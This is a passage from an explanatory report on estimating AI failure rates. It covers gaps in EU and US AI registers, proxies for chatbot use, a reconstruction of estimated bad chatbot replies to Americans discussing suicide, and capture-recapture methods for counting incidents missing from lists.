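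The EU database will have large gaps by design. The European Commission's *Article 49* requires only public bodies and those acting for them to register their use of a system, and the Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the database confirms that other users don't have to. If 5,000 private employers buy the same hiring software, the public will see one entry, from the developer. Systems for police, migration and border control will go into a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. Systems that control infrastructure such as water or electricity supplies will go into national registers.

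Older systems may be missing too. The main high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027, and *EU AI Act Update* (2026), by the American law firm Orrick, explains that they cover systems already on the market by then only if someone substantially modifies them. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not they are modified. Henning notes that lawmakers did not postpone the separate article on registration, so companies may have had to register from August 2026, more than a year before the database is due to open.

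The US federal AI inventory leaves out the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. GAO, the audit office of Congress, reviewed an earlier round of inventories from 23 civilian agencies and told fifteen agencies to add missing information and make their data follow the guidance. Some agencies still do not keep the required identifiers, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. If one of these agencies renames a system, an analyst may think the agency retired one system and launched another.

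Changes in reporting can also look like changes in use. NASA's entries rose from 18 in 2024 to 425 in 2025, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's use had not changed much. It had started to include research and development in its inventory. The growth of the total inventory is also uncertain, because there are two totals for 2024. Government Executive compares the 3,611 uses listed for 2025 with 1,757 for 2024, a rise of 105%. PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies* gives 2,133 for 2024, probably a later revision, which makes the rise 69%. If reported failures had doubled over the same year, failures per listed system would have fallen by 3% using the 1,757 total and risen by 18% using the 2,133 total.

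### One entry, ten users or ten million

Even a complete register with perfect dates counts systems rather than uses. In the hiring example, suppose the three employers with product P screened 300,000 applications during the year and the two with product Q screened 10,000. P then had 10 reported failures per million applications and Q had 100, although P had slightly more per system-year. The ranking reverses, as it did for chatbots A and B, because each system-year of P covered twelve times as many applications as a system-year of Q.

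The number of uses per system-year can vary greatly. OSHRC's entry for image editing covers at most 100 people. According to FedScoop, a White House budget official said in 2026 that more than three quarters of the major federal agencies had each given a chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. An analyst who counts the image editor and one agency's chatbot as one system each treats them as having the same number of opportunities to fail.

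The same problem affects trends. If the number of registered systems stays at 100 while people use each one three times as much, the incident rate per system-year will triple even though no system has become less reliable. This probably happens often with new software, because an organisation usually tries a system on a small team before extending it to everyone.

System-years work better when every system has a similar workload. A scanner can examine only so many patients a day, so two hospitals with the same model probably differ less in how much they use it than two companies that run the same chatbot. System-years also suit failures that depend little on use. If a supplier leaves job applicants' files publicly accessible online, the mistake is equally likely whether the employer has 50 applicants or 50,000, although the larger leak is far worse.

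Where a register gives the number of licences, the analyst can multiply each system's time in service by that number. For example, ten licences for six months make five licence-years. This is clearly better than treating every system as equal, but OSHRC's band of 1 to 100 licences leaves a single entry's exposure uncertain by a factor of 100.

### New versions and borrowed models

Updates may also change a system while its register entry stays the same. Suppose ten hospitals use a product all year, and the developer installs a new version on 1 July. There are eight reported failures before the update and two after it. The rate for the whole year is 1 failure per system-year, but the old version's rate is 1.6 (8 failures in 5 system-years) and the new version's is 0.4 (2 in 5). A hospital that wants to know whether the current version is safe needs the new version's rate, and the whole-year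 rate is 2.5 times that.

The split requires a record of every important update, which the EU's list of details does not include. Turri and Dzombak argue that AI incident records need longer and more detailed timelines than aviation or cybersecurity records do, and that these should include changes to the data and any retraining of the model. News reports seldom contain this information. A developer that runs the software on its own servers can replace the model for every customer overnight, and a customer may not know which version produced a particular error.

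Linking an incident to a register entry gets harder when one company makes the model and another makes the product. Stein and colleagues describe a chain of developers, hosts and application companies. The language-learning company Duolingo built a product, Duolingo Max, on OpenAI's GPT-4, and Microsoft hosts a model from the French developer Mistral on its servers. When such a product gives someone harmful advice, a news report may name only the product. The failure could belong to the entry for the application, the host's service or the model, and an analyst who lists it under all three counts the same failure three times.

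Counting by application is better for finding out which products are unsafe, since each has its own instructions and safeguards. To find a fault that many products share, the analyst has to group them by model, but a model in service for a year then counts as only one system-year, whether it supports one product or ten thousand. Models that anyone can download are the hardest to trace because, as Stein and colleagues note, companies and individuals can run them on their own hardware, where no large host sees the use.

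A register of models would solve part of this. McKernon and colleagues propose national registries in which developers would list their most advanced models before release and check the entries twice a year. Other companies would have to verify that a model was registered before using it. They could use that check to attach the model's identifier to each product, although McKernon and colleagues propose the check for enforcement, not for linking incidents.

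The registry that McKernon and colleagues propose would be less useful for counting. It would record facts such as a model's size, the computing power used to train it and the results of safety tests, but nothing on their list measures how much people use the model. Developers could also group models into families and update the information only for the most capable ones. This saves paperwork, but a cheaper model with far more users might then have no current entry of its own. The registry would also be confidential, so outside researchers might not be able to link anything to it.

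### Police facial recognition

When American police use facial recognition to look for a suspect, the software compares a photograph with a collection of faces and suggests possible matches. A wrong match can lead police to arrest an innocent person. Mengesha and colleagues tried to find out whether such arrests by state and local police were becoming more common relative to how often the software was used, but concluded that nobody could tell.

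The best count of use covers different police forces. From various dates in 2018 and 2019 until April 2023, seven federal agencies made about 60,000 searches in total, or roughly 2,000 per agency per year. State and local police do most of this kind of policing in the United States, and there is no systematic inventory of their searches. Multiplying the federal average by the number of local departments would be unwise, because a national agency and a small-town police force have little in common. Even a complete count of searches would be only a first step, since the researchers asked about people arrested on the basis of a match, and many searches presumably lead to no arrest.

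The researchers therefore used the share of places whose police have the technology instead. They extrapolated the trend up to 2020 and estimated a share of 24% for 2022 (range 19–27%) and 27% for 2024 (range 20–41%). This is in effect an estimate of how many entries a local police register would have, and such a register might reveal little about how much police use the technology. For example, one commercial service reported that police searches doubled between 2023 and 2024, while the estimated share of places rose by 8%, from 25% to 27%.

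The counts of wrongful arrests are no more certain. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) documented two cases a year in 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the AI Incident Database, Mengesha and colleagues found six matching entries for 2022, covering six arrests, and another six for 2024, covering between 15 and 71. Their question was about 2024 and 2025, but 2022 and 2024 were the years they could compare. Dividing each count by the estimated share of places using the technology gives opposite trends. Relative to the spread of the technology, wrongful arrests fell by about 11% between 2022 and 2024 by the ACLU's count, but at least doubled, and may have risen tenfold, by the database's.

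Mengesha and colleagues suggest that expert estimates or a targeted duty to disclose might show what share of arrests following a facial recognition match are mistaken. To calculate that share, police would have to record both the number of these arrests and how many were mistaken, because a list of departments that own the software would not include either number.

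## Estimating use from company figures, sales, traffic and surveys

A register would list ChatGPT once, although it has more than a billion weekly users. An analyst estimating how many conversations those users hold has to use figures that companies and researchers produce for other purposes, such as user counts, sales, website visits and survey answers. Few of these figures count conversations, so most of the work is converting them and judging how much error each conversion adds.

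### Tiers of evidence

Mengesha and colleagues sort evidence into four tiers, which they use for failures as well as exposure.

| Tier | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the number from an authoritative source | Crash reports that companies must file |
| 2 | Combine partial sources and proxies | Census figures multiplied by the share of people who tell a survey that they have received scam calls |
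| 3 | Ask experts for a plausible range | Wrongful arrests after a facial recognition match |
| 4 | Abstain | AI-assisted attacks on large financial firms |

An analyst moves down a tier only when the tier above has no data that fits the question. The final rate is only as trustworthy as the less trustworthy of its two inputs, the failure count and the usage estimate. For example, Mengesha and colleagues gave medium confidence to a rate that combined official crash reports (tier 1) with an estimate of miles driven (tier 2).

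The same number can belong to different tiers, depending on the question. OpenAI's count of ChatGPT users is close to a direct measurement of how many people use ChatGPT, but it is only one input to a tier 2 estimate of conversations on all chatbots. The tiers rank kinds of evidence rather than measured accuracy, so a well-run survey may be more accurate than an unaudited company figure.

Analysts should not give an estimate if the experts cannot agree, or if their range covers more than a factor of 100. Suppose experts think that a system handles between 10,000 and 1 million cases a year, the widest range allowed. The natural middle estimate is 100,000, which could be ten times too high or too low, so analysts could not use it to tell whether use has doubled.

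### What each proxy measures

Estimating use from a proxy, such as the number of licences, requires a conversion factor, which is the number of uses per unit. If an office has 1,000 chatbot licences and each licensed employee asks five questions a day, they ask 5,000 questions a day in total. If each employee later asks 20 questions a day, use quadruples but the number of licences stays the same. A proxy drifts when the number of uses per unit changes.

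| Proxy | Conversion into uses | Causes of drift |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold or licensed | Units × share in use × uses per unit | Idle licences, heavier use of each licence |
| Revenue | Revenue ÷ price × uses per purchase | Price changes, advertising, free users |
| App downloads | Downloads × share still active × uses per active user | Deleted apps, new phones, use through a browser |
| Web traffic share | One company's known use ÷ its share of visits | Use through apps or inside other products |
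| Tokens processed | Tokens ÷ tokens per use | Longer conversations, hidden reasoning, agents |
| Surveys | Share of people × population × uses per person | Wording, memory, who responds |

Subscriptions cover a small part of chatbot use. Faisal (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* that about one in twelve weekly users pays. OpenAI had announced more than 50 million subscribers in February, but part of the apparent doubling comes from a change in definition, since the 100 million figure includes business plans and the earlier one did not. Revenue is a worse guide to use because OpenAI also sells advertising on its cheaper plans and can earn more from the same number of conversations.

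Download counts include people who try an app once and delete it, so estimates of active users are better. TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) reports an estimate of monthly users for June 2026 by the market research firm Sensor Tower. In late July, *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026) cited internal company data that put ChatGPT close to 1 billion users a week. The two figures measure different things, so neither confirms the other. Sensor Tower's figure excludes people who use only a browser and includes people who open the app just once a month.

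Market researchers such as Similarweb estimate how visits divide among chatbot websites. If one chatbot has 600 million users and 60% of the visits, all chatbots together should have about 1 billion users. This works only if app use divides in the same way. Suppose the leading chatbot gets 60 visits through its website and 60 through its app, and its rivals get 40 and 20. Its true share is 67%, so dividing by 60% overstates the total by 11%. Chatbots inside other products can cause the opposite error, because people can get answers from Gemini within Google Search without visiting its website.

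Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model reads and writes. A developer can count them exactly, but the number per conversation varies widely, partly because a chatbot typically rereads the whole conversation before each reply. If each exchange adds 200 tokens, a conversation of 10 exchanges uses 200 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 11,000 tokens, and one of 20 uses 42,000. Two 10-exchange conversations therefore use about half as many tokens as one 20-exchange conversation. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments ask companies for their total volume of model use, but they concede that such data is coarse and that a survey may work as well.

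Surveys can cover every company's chatbots at once, but the results depend heavily on the question and the sample. Mengesha and colleagues cite a December 2025 survey in which 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information. In another survey, from October 2025, 35% of adults aged 18 to 49 used AI tools for mental health support at least once a week. The second figure should be lower than the first, because it counts only weekly use for one kind of health problem. The younger sample probably explains some of the difference, and "AI tools" is a broader term than "chatbots". Even so, the two surveys would lead to very different estimates of exposure.

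### Samples of real conversations

Most of these proxies do not show what people talk about, which matters when estimating how often AI systems fail in one kind of conversation, such as those about suicide. Researchers can study collections of real conversations, but people who share their chats are not typical users. The WildChat collection comes from people who agreed to make their conversations public in return for free access to a chatbot. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), 61.1% of the Australian conversations in WildChat concerned work, compared with 37.3% in OpenAI's global data. Australians may use ChatGPT more for work, but the difference is probably partly due to who shared their chats.

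Paying people for their chat histories also produces an unusual sample. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) covers 202,590 conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Two thirds of the participants were men, and all of them did paid tasks online. Collections like these can suggest what share of conversations is about a subject, but the total number of conversations must come from another source.

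An analyst also can't assume that conversations grow in step with users. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found that people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot on more days also held more conversations per day and sent more messages in each. Someone who has one conversation a week and someone who has three a day on five days both count as one weekly user, but the second has 15 times as many conversations. If occasional users start using a system regularly, conversations increase much faster than the user count. The paper did not find the same pattern in WildChat, whose users resembled Copilot's most active ones.

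### Sales figures in drug and device safety

Drug safety researchers have long had reports of side effects but no count of the people who took the drug. Manufacturers often estimate use from sales. They divide the total amount sold by a standard daily dose to get days of treatment, then divide by 365 to get patient-years.

Suppose a company sells 730 million 20 mg tablets in a year and receives 400 reports of a side effect. If the standard dose is 20 mg a day, the tablets cover 2 million patient-years of use, and the rate is 200 reports per million patient-years. If doctors usually prescribe 40 mg a day, the tablets cover only 1 million patient-years and the rate is 400. If pharmacies still have a fifth of the tablets in stock, use at the standard dose was 1.6 million patient-years and the rate is 250. Sales data also count tablets that patients buy but never take.

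A large difference can still be clear despite errors of this size. In 2001 Bayer withdrew the cholesterol drug cerivastatin after reports that it caused fatal muscle breakdown. In 2002 Staffa, Chang and Green, researchers at the FDA, divided the reported American deaths by the number of prescriptions. They found 3.16 deaths per million prescriptions for cerivastatin and no more than 0.19 for any similar drug. The prescription figures would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 16 to explain this gap, although doctors may also have reported deaths more readily for one drug than another.

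Sales figures for medical implants need a further correction because some patients die and surgeons remove some devices. If a company sells 10,000 implants a year for five years and 10% of those in use drop out each year, about 41,000 of the 50,000 sold are still in use at the end. For reusable machines, the number sold is a poor measure of how much hospitals use them, since one infusion pump may run all day while another sits in a cupboard.

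Conversions like these are harder to make for AI products. A chatbot subscription has no standard amount of use, and a new feature can change how people use it within weeks, whereas a tablet has a fixed strength and a usual dose that rarely changes much from year to year. The reason for use matters too. Stein and colleagues point to the FDA's monitoring of drug use as a model for asking AI companies how many requests concern therapy, medicine or the screening of job applicants.

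### What OpenAI publishes about use

The newest headline figure for ChatGPT is 1.2 billion weekly users. IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Adam Fry, OpenAI's head of consumer products, gave the figure on 2 November and said it had grown by 200 million in two months. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* dates the announcement to a developer conference in September. To build a monthly series, an analyst needs the date OpenAI counted the users rather than the date someone quoted the figure. If ChatGPT grew steadily from 1 billion users at the end of July, it had 1.2 billion at the end of September if OpenAI counted them then, but about 1.13 billion if the count was in early November.

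The 1.2 billion users may include some people more than once. Radar Digital points to a footnote in *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues. According to the footnote, OpenAI counted people who logged in by their accounts and everyone else by browser cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise returning visitors. Someone with a work account, a private account and a phone browser without a login could count three times. Double counting at a constant rate would not distort the growth trend. But it is unclear when OpenAI began to include visitors without a login in its public figures, and that change would have looked like growth.

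*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes OpenAI figures of about 18 billion messages a week from 700 million users in July 2025, or about 26 per user. At the same rate, 1.2 billion users would send about 31 billion a week. That estimate is probably too low, because people have been using ChatGPT more often.

OpenAI also runs a regular data series called Signals, which it uses to rank countries by messages per person. By late 2026, the series covered the third quarter of that year. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* shows how the share of messages from people aged 35 and over has changed since the second quarter of 2025. Ranks and relative changes allow comparisons but do not give counts. A country can climb from 40th to 30th place because its people send more messages or because people in ten other countries send fewer.

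OpenAI publishes these figures voluntarily, so it can stop publishing them or change what they include. It also uses its user count commercially, and has quoted the 1.2 billion to advertisers. According to Radar Digital, OpenAI's president has told employees to prioritize a measure of future revenue, which makes the number of active users less central.

### How OpenAI measured signs of suicidal intent

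In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If that rate still held a year later, it would amount to 1.8 million users a week. As of May 2026, Google had not released a comparable figure for Gemini, the second most used chatbot.

OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of risk and to good and bad replies, asked outside mental health experts to review them, and used a detection system to find matching conversations. Allowing for missed cases and false flags, the true share is

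share flagged × share of flags that are correct ÷ share of real cases found

Suppose a system flags 0.15% of users. If half the flags are correct and the system finds three quarters of the real cases, the true share is 0.10%. If 80% of the flags are correct and the system finds 40% of the real cases, the true share is 0.30%. OpenAI did not publish these two accuracy figures, and it warned that later measurements might not be comparable.

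OpenAI also reported how much its replies improved after it updated GPT-5 in October 2025. The first two columns below compare the updated model with the August version, and the last compares it with an older model, GPT-4o.

| Subject | Fall in bad replies in real use | Bad replies in hard tests, August → October | Fall in bad replies since GPT-4o, rated by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 73% → 8% | 39% |
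| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 23% → 9% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 80% | 50% → 3% | 42% |

"Bad" here means that a reply did not fully meet OpenAI's standards, a broader category than replies that encourage self-harm. The figures for real use show only the relative fall, not the rate before or after it. The test results include rates, but only for deliberately difficult conversations.

### Building the self-harm estimate

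Mengesha and colleagues combined these figures with others to estimate how often chatbots respond badly to Americans who seek support about suicide or self-harm. News reports were little help because the AI Incident Database had only two matching cases for 2024. The table shows the calculation for one week at the start of the period and one at the end.

| Step | January 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
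| Weekly ChatGPT users worldwide | 140 million | 850 million |
| × US share of users (18%) | 25 million | 153 million |
| ÷ ChatGPT's share of chatbot web traffic (75%, then 63%) | 34 million | 243 million |
| × share of users with relevant conversations (0.15%) | 50,000 | 364,000 |
| × share of bad responses (60%, then 8%) | 30,000 | 29,000 |

The third step uses the number of American ChatGPT users to estimate how many Americans use any chatbot. For the last step, Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's test results to estimate that 60% of responses were bad until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October onward.

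They filled in the missing months by assuming steady change and added up each year. Their totals are about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, with 2.4 million and 4 million bad responses, from which they go on to calculate a trend with probabilities. Straight lines between the figures for users and traffic shares above come close to these totals:

| Period | Average weekly US users, all chatbots | Relevant conversations | Bad responses |
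|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 54 million | 4.2 million | 2.5 million |
| January–July 2025 | 121 million | 5.5 million | 3.3 million |
| August–September 2025 | 187 million | 2.4 million | 0.5 million |
| October–December 2025 | 227 million | 4.4 million | 0.4 million |
| All of 2025 | 159 million | 12.4 million | 4.2 million |

In this reconstruction, about 80% of the bad responses in 2025 occur in the first seven months. The weekly number reaches about 148,000 in July and drops to 54,000 in August, when the assumed share of bad responses falls from 60% to 20%. By December it is slightly lower than in January 2024. The yearly totals show only an increase, and Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within a period.

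### Testing each link

The next table changes one assumption at a time and recalculates the totals. All figures are in millions.

| Assumption | Conversations, 2024 | Conversations, 2025 | Bad responses, 2024 | Bad responses, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction above | 4.2 | 12.4 | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| More user counts for 2025 | 4.2 | 13.6 | 2.5 | 4.7 |
| US share of 13% | 3.1 | 9.1 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
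| ChatGPT only | 3.0 | 8.1 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| No improvement at other companies | 4.2 | 12.4 | 2.5 | 5.3 |
| One conversation per flagged message | 36 | 106 | 21 | 36 |
| GPT-4o responds badly 17% of the time | 4.2 | 12.4 | 0.7 | 1.8 |

Interpolating the missing months causes little error. A straight line from January to December 2025 gives 600 million ChatGPT users in July, when the real count was about 700 million. The software company Panto also lists 400 million for February, where the line gives 350 million. Including both counts in the interpolation raises the 2025 totals by around a tenth.

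The US share is less certain. Panto quotes OpenAI as saying that Americans sent 330 million of the 2.5 billion daily messages, which is 13% rather than 18%. Americans may send fewer messages per person, or the 18% may be too high. SMEStreet's *OpenAI Signals Report Highlights AI Use Trends In India* reports that India had passed 100 million weekly users and was the largest market after the United States. This provides only a weak check, that Americans were probably at least 11% of the roughly 900 million users at the time.

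A constant error in the US share would change the estimates for both years by the same factor, so it would not affect the growth estimate. However, Chatterji and colleagues found faster growth in lower-income countries, which suggests that the US share was shrinking. If it fell from 20% in 2024 to 16% in 2025, American conversations would have grown by a factor of 2.4 rather than 3.

Dividing by web traffic also counts a person once for each chatbot they use. In the December 2025 survey, 72% of those who had asked chatbots about health had used ChatGPT and 47% had used Gemini, so at least 19% had used both. This is a problem if someone who uses several chatbots discusses suicidal thoughts with only one of them.

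The assumption that OpenAI's figures apply to every chatbot matters more as OpenAI's share of the market falls. Other companies' chatbots account for 1.2 million of the relevant conversations in 2024 and 4.3 million in 2025. People use different chatbots for different things. *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, from the United Nations University, reports that 4.2% of ChatGPT messages are about programming. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* cites a figure of 35% for the share of conversations with Anthropic's Claude that involve computer and mathematical tasks. The categories and units differ, but hardly enough to explain an eightfold gap. Character.AI, whose monthly users rose from 28 million to 45 million between 2024 and 2025, may instead have a larger share of conversations about personal distress than ChatGPT.

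The calculation also assumes that every company's responses improved when OpenAI updated ChatGPT. There is no obvious reason why a new OpenAI model in August 2025 would make Gemini or Character.AI safer. If their share of bad responses stayed at 60%, the 2025 total would be 5.3 million.

The largest uncertainty in the number of conversations comes from counting each user as one conversation a week. OpenAI's figure of 0.05% of messages, applied to July 2025 volumes, gives 9 million messages a week with signs of suicidal thoughts, compared with about 1 million users. The original estimate would be about right if all of a user's messages belonged to one conversation, but there would be nearly nine times as many conversations if each message came from a separate one. The true number is probably much closer to the lower end, because people tend to send several messages about the same problem.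 A conversation that runs into a second week also counts twice, which raises the estimate slightly.

OpenAI measured the 0.15% figure only once, worldwide, in late 2025, but the calculation applies it to Americans in every week since January 2024. Chatterji and colleagues found that early users were disproportionately male. Those users may have confided in chatbots more or less often than later ones. The December 2025 survey gives a rough check on growth. The share of American adults who had used chatbots for health information doubled in a year, while the estimated number of relevant conversations tripled. Both could be right, because the survey counts each person once, however often they use a chatbot.

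The share of bad responses is the weakest part of the estimate. Mengesha and colleagues took it from OpenAI's hard tests, so the true numbers of bad responses are probably much lower. If ordinary conversations went wrong a tenth as often as the tests, there would be 240,000 bad responses in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025. The percentage increase between the two years would be the same, provided that responses improved equally in tests and in ordinary use. Between August and October 2025, the share of bad responses about suicide and self-harm fell by similar amounts, 61% in the tests and 65% in real use. For psychosis and similar conditions, it fell by 89% in the tests but only 65% in real use.

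The earlier improvement over GPT-4o is less well supported. Going from 60% to 8% is a fall of 87%, but the experts who compared GPT-4o with the October model found a fall of only 52%. If the October model responded badly 8% of the time, their comparison implies that GPT-4o did so about 17% of the time. Bad responses would then have grown 2.5 times between 2024 and 2025, rather than 1.7 times. The experts rated a different set of conversations, so neither figure is clearly right.

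The estimate could also be too low. If each relevant reply had an independent 8% chance of being bad, a conversation with ten of them would have a 57% chance of containing at least one bad reply. Some paying users may also have kept using GPT-4o after GPT-5 became the default. OpenAI could replace this part of the estimate with a direct measurement for ChatGPT, because it must have estimated the rate of bad replies in real use before and after the update to calculate a 65% fall.

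## Estimating unreported failures from overlapping lists

An estimate of use gives the denominator of a failure rate, but the count of failures is still too low because many never reach a database. Capture-recapture estimates how many failures are missing from every list by measuring how much the lists overlap. If two people search separately for AI incidents, the less their findings overlap, the more incidents they have probably both missed.

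### Fish, patients and software faults

The Danish marine biologist C.G. Johannes Petersen used the method to count plaice. A biologist catches some fish, marks them and puts them back, then catches a second batch later. If 30% of the second batch carry a mark, the first catch probably contained about 30% of all the fish. Frederick Lincoln described the same calculation in 1930, so statisticians call it the Lincoln-Petersen estimator. The idea is older, though. According to HRDAG's *All is Not Lost with Incomplete Datasets*, John Graunt used it in the 1600s to estimate mortality. (HRDAG, the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, estimates killings in armed conflicts.)

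Epidemiologists use lists of patients instead of catches. Someone who appears in both a hospital's records and a laboratory's is like a fish caught twice. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) cites studies that estimated how many cases a cancer registry had missed and the true number of people with tuberculosis in Portugal. Software companies can have two reviewers check a program separately, then use the number of faults that both find to estimate how many neither found. Gadrich and Katriel (2017), in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, describe this approach as widely used in software testing.

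### The two-list formula

Suppose list A contains *n*₁ incidents, list B contains *n*₂, and *m* incidents are on both. The total number of incidents, *N*, is unknown. List A contains a share *n*₁ ÷ *N* of all incidents. If it contains the same share of the incidents on list B, then

*m* ÷ *n*₂ = *n*₁ ÷ *N*

and therefore

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*

For example, list A has 120 incidents, list B has 80, and 24 are on both. List A has 30% of the incidents on list B, so it probably has about 30% of all incidents, and the estimated total is 120 × 80 ÷ 24 = 400.

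| | On list B | Not on list B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On list A | 24 | 96 | 120 |
| Not on list A | 56 | 224 (estimated) | 280 |
| Total | 80 | 320 | 400 |

The analyst has seen 176 incidents (24 + 96 + 56). The other 224 are on neither list, and the reporting fraction for the two lists together is 176 ÷ 400, or 44%.

The simple formula tends to give too high a total when the overlap is small, and it gives no answer at all when nothing overlaps. The statistician Douglas Chapman proposed a correction:

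*N* = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) ÷ (*m* + 1) − 1

In the example this gives 121 × 81 ÷ 25 − 1 = 391. The overlap also varies by chance, and the standard error of Chapman's estimate measures how much that matters:

√[(*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)(*n*₁ − *m*)(*n*₂ − *m*) ÷ ((*m* + 1)²(*m* + 2))]

The standard error here is 57 incidents. An approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from 279 to 503 incidents. The corresponding range for the reporting fraction is 35% to 63%.

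Short lists give much less precise estimates. With lists of 15 and 10 and an overlap of 3, Chapman's estimate is 43 and the interval runs from 16 to 70. The lower limit is impossible because the analyst has already seen 22 incidents. Calculating the interval on the logarithm of the number of unseen cases avoids such limits, and gives 305 to 534 in the larger example. Berenberg and Bagrow (2018) had the same difficulty in *Inferring the size of the causal universe* when comparing collections of statements about cause and effect, such as "virus causes sickness". They estimated that the collections held 0.198% of all the cause-effect relationships people believe in, with an uncertainty of 0.174 percentage points.

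### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes a closed population, meaning that both lists draw on the same set of events over the same period. Suppose list A covers only chatbots, but half of the 80 incidents on list B involve robots and so could never have been on list A. After removing the robot incidents, the analyst estimates 120 × 40 ÷ 24 = 200 chatbot incidents and has no estimate for robots.

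The method also assumes that the analyst matches entries correctly. If the analyst misses six of the 24 shared incidents because the lists describe them differently, the estimate rises from 400 to 533. Six false matches would lower it to 320. Duplicates can also inflate the estimate. If 20 of the entries on list B repeat other entries that are not on list A, list B contains only 60 distinct incidents, and the correct estimate is 300.

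The lists must be independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't change an incident's chance of being on the other. This assumption fails if, for example, people compile one list by copying from the other.

Finally, the simplest version assumes that every incident has the same chance of appearing on a given list. Suppose there are 100 prominent incidents, each with a 60% chance of appearing on either list, and 800 obscure ones, each with a 5% chance. On average, each list contains 60 prominent incidents and 40 obscure ones, and 36 prominent incidents and 2 obscure ones appear on both. The formula gives 100 × 100 ÷ 38 = 263, less than a third of the true total of 900. The estimate is too low because prominent incidents are more likely to appear on both lists, which makes the lists overlap heavily even when they are compiled independently.

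An analyst who can tell the two groups apart can apply the formula to each. This gives the correct totals of 60 × 60 ÷ 36 = 100 prominent incidents and 40 × 40 ÷ 2 = 800 obscure ones. The lists then need to be independent only within each group, an assumption that *drpop* (2021), a paper on software for these estimates, recommends as more flexible. However, the figure of 800 depends on only two shared incidents, and a third would cut it to 533.

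### How much dependence matters

Statisticians measure dependence between two lists with an odds ratio:

odds ratio = (on both × on neither) ÷ (only on A × only on B)

The odds ratio equals 1 if the lists are independent. If it is 3, the odds of appearing on list A are three times as high for incidents on list B as for incidents not on list B. Rearranging the formula shows that the number of unseen incidents in the example is 224 times the odds ratio.

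| Odds ratio | Unseen incidents | Total | Reporting fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 112 | 288 | 61% |
| 1 | 224 | 400 | 44% |
| 2 | 448 | 624 | 28% |
| 3 | 672 | 848 | 21% |
| 5 | 1,120 | 1,296 | 14% |

If the odds ratio is 3, the estimated total more than doubles, to 848. That is far outside the confidence interval of 279 to 503, which accounts for chance but not for dependence between the lists. Longer lists would narrow the interval but wouldn't correct the error caused by dependence.

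Two lists are not enough to estimate the odds ratio, because they provide three counts and there are four unknowns: the total, the chance of appearing on each list, and the odds ratio. Lum and Ball (2015), in *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence*, instead used odds ratios from other populations. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics had compared two official lists of killings by police, with 1,681 killings on both and 3,643 on only one. Assuming the lists were independent, the Bureau estimated 7,427 killings over eight years, including 2,103 on neither list. But officials in 26 states had found deaths for one of the lists solely through the media, and Lum and Ball argued that a victim prominent enough to be in the news was probably also more likely to be on the other list.

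They used data on killings in Colombia, Guatemala, Kosovo, Sierra Leone and Syria, where HRDAG had at least three lists. Depending on the country, between 68% and 93% of the pairs of lists showed positive dependence. If the American lists were similar, police had killed about 10,000 people rather than 7,427, which implies an odds ratio of roughly 2.4. The comparison is debatable because most of the foreign data came from armed conflicts, although the Colombian data included a police list and one based partly on news reports. AI researchers have no such collection of odds ratios to use.

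### A news list and a list of death certificates

The closest parallel to an AI incident database is probably *The Counted*, a list of deaths at the hands of American police that *The Guardian* compiled from news reports. In *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics*, Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues (2017) compared this list with official statistics based on death certificates. They first removed cases from the list that did not fit the official definition, such as deaths from domestic violence by officers. They could not match 95 of the remaining 1,086 cases by name, so they assumed that the official statistics included these at the same rate as the others.

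For 2015, they put 487 deaths on both lists, 599 only on the newspaper's and 36 only in the official statistics. The formula gives 44 on neither list and 1,166 in total. The newspaper's list therefore included 93% of the deaths, and the official statistics 45%.

The official statistics were much more likely to omit deaths from Tasers and other non-firearm causes than deaths from shootings. Such a gap in one list does not bias the estimate if the other list is equally likely to include both kinds of death. Feldman and colleagues could not check whether this was true of the newspaper's list, because they had no details of the deaths it had missed.

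They did test for dependence, using a value of 0.93 that they describe as the highest correlation between lists in Lum and Ball's paper. In that paper, however, 0.93 is the share of list pairs in Kosovo with positive dependence, not the strength of that dependence. A better test applies the odds ratio of 2.4 implied by Lum and Ball's American estimate. This raises the estimate of unseen deaths from 44 to 106 but the total by only 5%, because the newspaper's list was already nearly complete. The same odds ratio would raise the total in the 400-incident example by 78%.

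Feldman and colleagues also note that news-based lists of police killings contain nearly the same cases. If they had compared *The Counted* with another newspaper's list of the same 1,086 deaths, the formula would have given a total of 1,086. They would have concluded that the lists had missed no deaths, although death certificates recorded 36 more.

### Two AI databases that read the same news

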